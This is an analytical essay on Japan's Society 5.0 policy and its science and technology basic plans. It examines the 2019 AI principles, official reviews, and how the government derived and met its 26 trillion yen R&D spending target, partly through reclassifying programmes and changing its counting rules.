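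The Cabinet Office specified its audience more clearly than the Fifth Plan did. The seven principles are for society, especially legislators and public officials. A second set is for developers and operators, but it takes up less than a page, compared with about four for the first, and the document's diagram leaves its content to individual guidelines and rules. Both sets are things that people should "keep in mind", and there is no penalty for failing to do so.

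Later government documents still refer to the principles. Japan's action plan on business and human rights, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Japan*, lists them among the measures already in place, and a later Cabinet Office paper on AI treats them as a policy to build on. The ethics procedure produced a forum, a list of issues and a set of principles within about three years. Binding duties came much more slowly, and even the AI Promotion Act of 2025 appears to rely mainly on guidance and cooperation.

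### The official review of 2020

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's expert panel began reviewing the Fifth Plan in August 2019 and finished on 5 June 2020. It found that Japan had largely met the plan's targets for start-ups and for cooperation between companies and universities, but not those for young researchers and women.

The panel judged that Society 5.0 was only halfway to being established, although smart-city projects, in which local governments use shared data to run services, had made some progress. Japan had proposed the concept before other countries but failed to make full use of it. The panel blamed an insufficient definition, vested interests and a misguided insistence on treating everyone alike, which left people with little motive to change. It also found a serious lack of urgency and speed. The pandemic then made it obvious how far Japan had fallen behind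 in digitalisation.

These criticisms deserve some weight because they came from the council that had drafted the plan. The admission about the definition deserves more, since Harayama had defended the definition as deliberately open. The panel was less exact about causes. "Vested interests" could mean ministries, professional bodies or established companies, which would each need a different remedy.

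Smart cities spread after the review. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's secretariat counted 33 participating local governments and areas in fiscal 2020 and 141 in fiscal 2023, against a target of about 100. Like the chatbot count, this one includes every place with a project, however modest.

Another explanation for the slow progress is that the government had too few people who understood AI. Ichikawa (2025) argues that only the communications and economy ministries had any expertise in it, and even they had little. The Cabinet Office, which writes strategy for the whole government, depended on officials lent for short periods, mostly by those two ministries. Ichikawa uses this to explain why Japan kept revising its AI strategy. The technology was also changing fast, so any government would have had to make some revisions. But the April 2022 revision shifted the focus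 to deploying AI in society, which the Fifth Plan had already made part of its model six years earlier.

### Society 5.0 in the Sixth and Seventh Plans

The Sixth Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 26 March 2021, kept Society 5.0 at its centre but redefined it as a sustainable and resilient society that keeps people safe and in which each person can achieve their own form of well-being. The new definition dropped the earlier reference to the "right amount" of goods and services. MEXT (2024) describes about two years of preparation for the plan, during which the Diet also revised the Basic Law and added "Innovation" to its name.

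According to the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's outline of the Sixth Plan, part of the reason was that digitalisation had become an end in itself, and organisations had mostly used it to do their existing work more efficiently. The outline also links Society 5.0 to "trust" and "sharing", which it presents as traditional Japanese values.

Part of this change had already appeared in the Cabinet Office's 2019 AI principles, where a footnote describes Society 5.0 as a sustainable, human-centric society whose members pursue their own well-being while respecting that of others. The ethics work therefore seems to have anticipated the later definition, though the UN Sustainable Development Goals and the pandemic also influenced it in the same direction.

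The new definition is no easier to test than the old one, since well-being is harder to measure than deliveries. But the government did improve its monitoring. It drew up charts connecting each programme to a larger goal, and separated the direct results of policy, such as the number of prefectures using SIP4D, from the wider effects it hoped for.

Industry continued to support Society 5.0. *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* (2018), from the electronics association JEITA, tied the spread of AI to the concept. In January 2025 JEITA still considered the concept ahead of its time, but thought the Sixth Plan had not updated it enough for the changes in AI and world politics. It asked for a road map for each field and a strategy for where Japanese companies would make money. Foreign firms dominated cloud services and AI chips, and JEITA repeated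 the gibe that Japan had become a "digital tenant farmer".

JEITA's members would sell much of the equipment for Society 5.0, so their criticism is more informative than their support. Nine years after the Fifth Plan, its most committed backers thought putting AI into use had only just begun. They recommended the method of SIP's third phase, which tracks whether the market, society and the rules are ready for a technology as well as whether the technology works.

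In the Seventh Plan of 27 March 2026, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation gives Society 5.0 a smaller role, keeping the "conventional Society 5.0" only "in mind" when it describes the country's future. No chapter title includes the term, although the Sixth Plan's main chapter was named after it. The aim is now a "strong economy" that can pay for solving social problems, in a society whose national security is assured. Individual well-being remains part of the definition, but linking science with national security is one of the plan's six pillars.

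The spiral has fared better than the name, at least as an aspiration. The Seventh Plan calls for research and social implementation to advance together instead of in stages, and it treats using new technology as a process of reaching agreement among citizens, companies, researchers and officials. It also lists attachment to "linear innovation" among the reasons for Japan's decline, ten years after the Fifth Plan called on researchers and companies to abandon it.

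## Where did the 26 trillion yen target come from, and was it met?

The government aimed for public and private spending on research and development to total at least 4% of GDP, with its own spending at 1% of GDP. It estimated that meeting the 1% goal would cost about 26 trillion yen over the five years if nominal GDP (not adjusted for inflation) grew by an average of 3.3% a year. It also promised to keep this goal consistent with its June 2015 plan for repairing the public finances.

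The 26 trillion yen was for all of science and technology, including university grants, energy research and military prototypes. The plan's section on investment sets no amount for AI.

### The arithmetic

If GDP in the first year is G and grows by 3.3% a year, 1% of GDP over five years adds up to:

0.01 × G × (1 + 1.033 + 1.033² + 1.033³ + 1.033⁴) = 0.01 × G × 5.34

For this to equal 26 trillion yen, G has to be about 487 trillion. GDP then reaches about 554 trillion in fiscal 2020, and the five-year average is 520 trillion.

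These figures were modest by the government's own standards. Abe told the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation in November 2015 that he wanted a GDP of 600 trillion yen. Keidanren had assumed that Japan would reach that level by 2020 and calculated that spending 1% of GDP would cost 28 trillion yen. The government's target was therefore less than 1% of the GDP it hoped for.

A revision to GDP was another reason the government could spend 26 trillion yen and still miss its target of 1% of GDP. In December 2016 government statisticians revised GDP upwards by about 6%, partly because they had begun to count research itself as investment. GDP had been about 500 trillion yen in 2015, so a revision of 4% would have been enough to lift it to the 520 trillion average without any growth. Growth slower than 3.3% kept GDP lower than planned, but after the revision the economy would have had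 to shrink for 26 trillion yen to equal 1%.

### How the government settled on the number

Ministries argued over the target for half of 2015. In June the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, objected to setting any target for spending. It wanted targets for results. Japan already spent more on R and D relative to GDP than other leading economies, at 3.67% in 2011, and the council thought it got little for the money. Japan's science budget came to 48 million yen for each research paper published, compared with 35 million in the United States and 13 million in Britain. (This is a crude measure, since a science budget pays for much besides papers.)

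The education ministry replied four days later. It said that nearly all the growth in the science budget since 1989 had come before 2005, and that even the targets the government missed had helped protect spending. It also cited a study of Japanese factories from 1987 to 2007, which found that public research had raised their productivity in good times and bad. The study supports funding public research, but it doesn't show that 1% of GDP is the right amount.

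Each side chose foreign examples that supported its case. The Fiscal System Council noted that the United States, Britain, the European Union and China had no such target for government spending, while the education ministry cited Germany and South Korea, which did have one.

In October the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked for 26 trillion yen, and Keidanren for 28 trillion. On 24 November the Fiscal System Council called 1% unrealistic, because it would mean raising the science budget by a quarter, or at least 1 trillion yen a year. On the same day Abe promised that the plan would contain a clear target. The drafting panel of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation left the number blank until 10 December, when Aiko Shimajiri, the minister for science policy, told the panel that the government had agreed on 1% and 26 trillion yen after talks that went up to the political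 level.

A paper put to the panel on 26 November argued for the 1% figure. The government paid for just under 20% of Japan's R&D, and the paper proposed raising this to about 30%, as in other countries. Total R&D was about 4% of GDP, so government R&D spending would be "about 4% × 0.3", or 1.2% of GDP, which the paper rounded to 1%.

### Two goals, two kinds of statistics

A bigger problem with this calculation than rounding is that the two goals are measured differently. For the 4% goal, statisticians survey companies, universities and institutes about how much they spent on research. For the 1% goal, officials add up the science budgets of the state, the prefectures and the largest cities. These budgets include training and administration, and they record money set aside rather than spent. Officials also add supplementary budgets that increase spending during the year, but don't subtract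 those that cut it.

The budget count is therefore much higher. For fiscal 2014 it was about 4.4 trillion yen, while the government's contribution in the survey was about 3.3 trillion. If that ratio holds, 1% of GDP in the budget count is about 0.75% in the survey, or 19% of total R&D spending if that total is 4% of GDP. Japan could have met both goals exactly without changing the government's share of research costs.

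This confusion already existed by 2006, when Ryuji Shimoda pointed out that the 1% in the second plan seemed to come from the survey and that the education ministry had later applied it to budgets.

### Targets and results since 1996

A Cabinet Office retrospective, 内閣府's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画の30年間の振り返り* (2024), lists the target and result for each completed plan. All amounts are in trillions of yen.

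| Plan | Fiscal years | Target | Result | Annual GDP growth assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1996–2000 | 17 | 17.6 | none stated |
| Second | 2001–2005 | 24 | 21.1 | 3.5% |
| Third | 2006–2010 | 25 | 21.7 | 3.1% |
| Fourth | 2011–2015 | 25 | 22.9 | 2.8% |
| Fifth | 2016–2020 | 26 | 26.1 | 3.3% |

The first target came from a 1992 promise to double government R&D spending. From the second plan onwards, the government based its targets on 1% of GDP and missed them three times in a row. The fifth plan was the first in twenty years to meet its spending target.

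Officials published three totals for the fifth plan because the government was still adding money. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation gave a total of 23.8 trillion yen in its June 2020 review, which included money only up to the initial budget for fiscal 2020. By 30 October, the Cabinet Office had counted 24.6 trillion yen across initial and supplementary budgets, reserve funds and local government money. The extra 0.8 trillion seems to be mostly supplementary money from the first months of the pandemic. The retrospective's total of 26.1 trillion yen is another 1.5 trillion higher, and most of that increase presumably came from money the Diet added late in the fiscal year.

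The yearly figures in the October count show that the money came late. The second column below shows what the target implied for each year, calculated with the formula above.

| Fiscal year | Path to 26 trillion yen | Counted by October 2020 | Of which initial state budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.87 | 4.45 | 3.57 |
| 2017 | 5.03 | 4.46 | 3.59 |
| 2018 | 5.19 | 4.77 | 3.84 |
| 2019 | 5.37 | 5.15 | 4.24 |
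| 2020 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 4.38 |

Spending was below the path to the target in each of the first four years and exceeded it only in the last. Earlier peaks also came from supplementary budgets, which added about 1.1 trillion yen in fiscal 2009 and 1.0 trillion in fiscal 2012. A university can't easily use a single large payment in a crisis year to employ researchers for a decade, though it can buy equipment with it.

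### Public works as innovation

In April 2017, when spending was well below the level needed to reach the investment target, CSTI adopted a policy on promoting Society 5.0 and meeting the target. The ministries then registered additional programmes as science and innovation. CSTI published the ones it accepted for the fiscal 2018 budget in *平成30年度予算概算要求における新たな科学技術イノベーション関連事業の特定について* (総合科学技術・イノベーション会議, 2017).

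One group was new programmes, for which the ministries had requested 105.2 billion yen. Many were plainly research, such as a 10 billion yen project on AI chips and new kinds of computing. Nearly a quarter of the money was for military prototypes, including a fighter engine. Another 367 million yen was for the National Museum of Nature and Science to replace its fire alarms and repair the wall around its nature park.

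The other group consisted of existing programmes into which ministries would introduce advanced technology. These came to 210.7 billion yen:

- public works: 121.7 billion
- training for science and innovation: 34.8 billion
- support for companies, farms and others adopting new technology: 24.0 billion
- medicine and care: 23.8 billion
- farming, forestry and fisheries programmes run by the state: 3.0 billion
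- other fields: 3.3 billion

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation set three conditions for a programme to qualify. The programme had to change clearly between fiscal 2017 and 2018, the change had to bring in advanced technology or something similar, and the ministry had to leave out any unrelated spending. But "advanced" meant only that people in the field had not used the technology much before. A programme to restore salmon stocks qualified, as did part of a programme to control deer damage in forests.

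Reclassification accounted for most of the increase in the final science budget for fiscal 2018. The budget rose by 252.1 billion yen, or 7%, according to the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's secretariat, and 191.5 billion of the increase was existing programmes newly classed as innovation. The land and transport ministry's science budget more than doubled, from 76.5 billion to 182.5 billion yen, and 100 billion of that was reclassified spending. The part of the budget mainly intended to promote science grew by only 0.9%.

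The target was for R&D investment, and the panel had justified the 1% by comparing the shares of national research that other governments funded. Paying for road building that uses digital surveying doesn't bring Japan's share closer to theirs. There is still a case for counting such spending, because the Fifth Plan also wanted new technology in use, and a ministry that requires builders to survey digitally is helping with that.

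### The new counting method of January 2018

The government also changed how it counted the rest of its science and technology spending. Until then, each ministry had decided for itself which programmes qualified as science and technology. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's secretariat said that ministries had registered their spending inconsistently and that outsiders could not easily tell what the total contained. It wanted a stricter definition as the starting point for raising spending to 1% of GDP.

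Under the new method, officials take the standard review sheet that ministries fill in for almost every state programme and assign it to one or more of 281 categories. The method draws partly on the OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to R and D statistics. Under the manual, work counts as R and D if it is novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and able to produce reproducible results. The Japanese count also includes bringing research results to market, collecting data and setting standards, and any programme whose operator adopts a technology it has not used much before. It excludes programmes that use familiar technology or new methods not based on science.

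The new method added some items and removed others. The secretariat of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation listed 40 that were removed, including the upkeep of the immigration inspection system, airport maintenance and contributions to the World Health Organization. For fiscal 2018, the education ministry's total fell by about 200 billion yen, probably because the new count leaves out the cost of undergraduate teaching. The economy ministry's total rose by 93 billion yen and the environment ministry's by 52 billion. Overall, the secretariat found that the method added 79.1 billion yen to the fiscal 2018 budget. It recalculated the two previous years in the same way, which added 89.3 billion yen for 2017 and 99.5 billion for 2016.

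This improved transparency, since officials also published the category of each programme they rejected. The recalculation also prevented the new method from creating a false rise between 2017 and 2018. But it made the fifth plan look better in comparison with earlier plans, whose totals officials had not recalculated.

Together, the new method and the reclassified programmes added about 0.46 trillion yen in the plan's first three years. The government passed its target by only 0.1 trillion yen, so it would have narrowly missed without these changes. The total would have been about 25.6 trillion yen, and probably less, because the same rules applied in 2019 and 2020. Most of the rise from the fourth plan's 22.9 trillion yen was still additional money.

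### How much went to AI

The 281 categories sort programmes by activity and purpose, not by technology, so they give no total for AI. The December 2017 list allows a rough estimate for new programmes. Thirteen of them have AI in their titles, and the ministries requested about 15 billion yen for these, or 14% of the money for new programmes. Two AI chip projects made up 12.6 billion yen of that request. The whole science budget for fiscal 2018 was 3.84 trillion yen, about 250 times the request for the thirteen programmes.

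The list leaves out projects that were already running, such as RIKEN's AI centre, so it does not show the government's full AI budget. Several of the thirteen programmes also combine AI with robotics or genomic medicine.

### The 4% goal and the review's doubts

Japan missed its goal of raising public and private R&D spending to 4% of GDP. The Cabinet Office puts the figure at 3.5% for the fifth plan, the same as for the fourth. With GDP above 520 trillion yen, the shortfall of half a percentage point came to at least 2.6 trillion yen a year. Most of this would have had to come from companies, which fund most of Japan's research and which the government can influence only indirectly, through tax relief or joint projects.

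In its 2020 review, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation questioned whether a share of GDP was the right target. Japan's R&D spending was high relative to GDP but was growing more slowly than in the United States, China and elsewhere. A country with a stagnant economy can keep a high percentage while its rivals outspend it by more each year. The percentage shows how much of its income a country devotes to research, but it is a poor measure of whether Japanese laboratories can keep up with foreign ones.

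### The Sixth and Seventh Plans

The Sixth Plan set targets of 30 trillion yen for government R&D and about 120 trillion for public and private R&D together. In the Seventh Plan, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation reported a government total of 43.6 trillion yen, which includes money in long-term funds that agencies will spend only during the Seventh Plan period. Public and private R&D came to 86.3 trillion yen in the first four years, an average of 21.6 trillion a year. Japan would have needed 33.7 trillion in the fifth year to reach 120 trillion, and the council expected it to miss the target.

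The government could overshoot by 45% while the country as a whole fell short partly because a deposit in a fund counts as government investment at once, but as R&D only when somebody spends it. This difference may also help explain a contrast in the Seventh Plan. The council reports that science budgets grew from about 17 trillion yen in the first plan to over 40 trillion in the sixth, yet R&D spending in universities has been flat since 2000.

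For the Seventh Plan, the council wants to give universities more stable basic funding and shift research money from equipment to people. It also wants to put security-related money into basic research, which could raise the government's total again.
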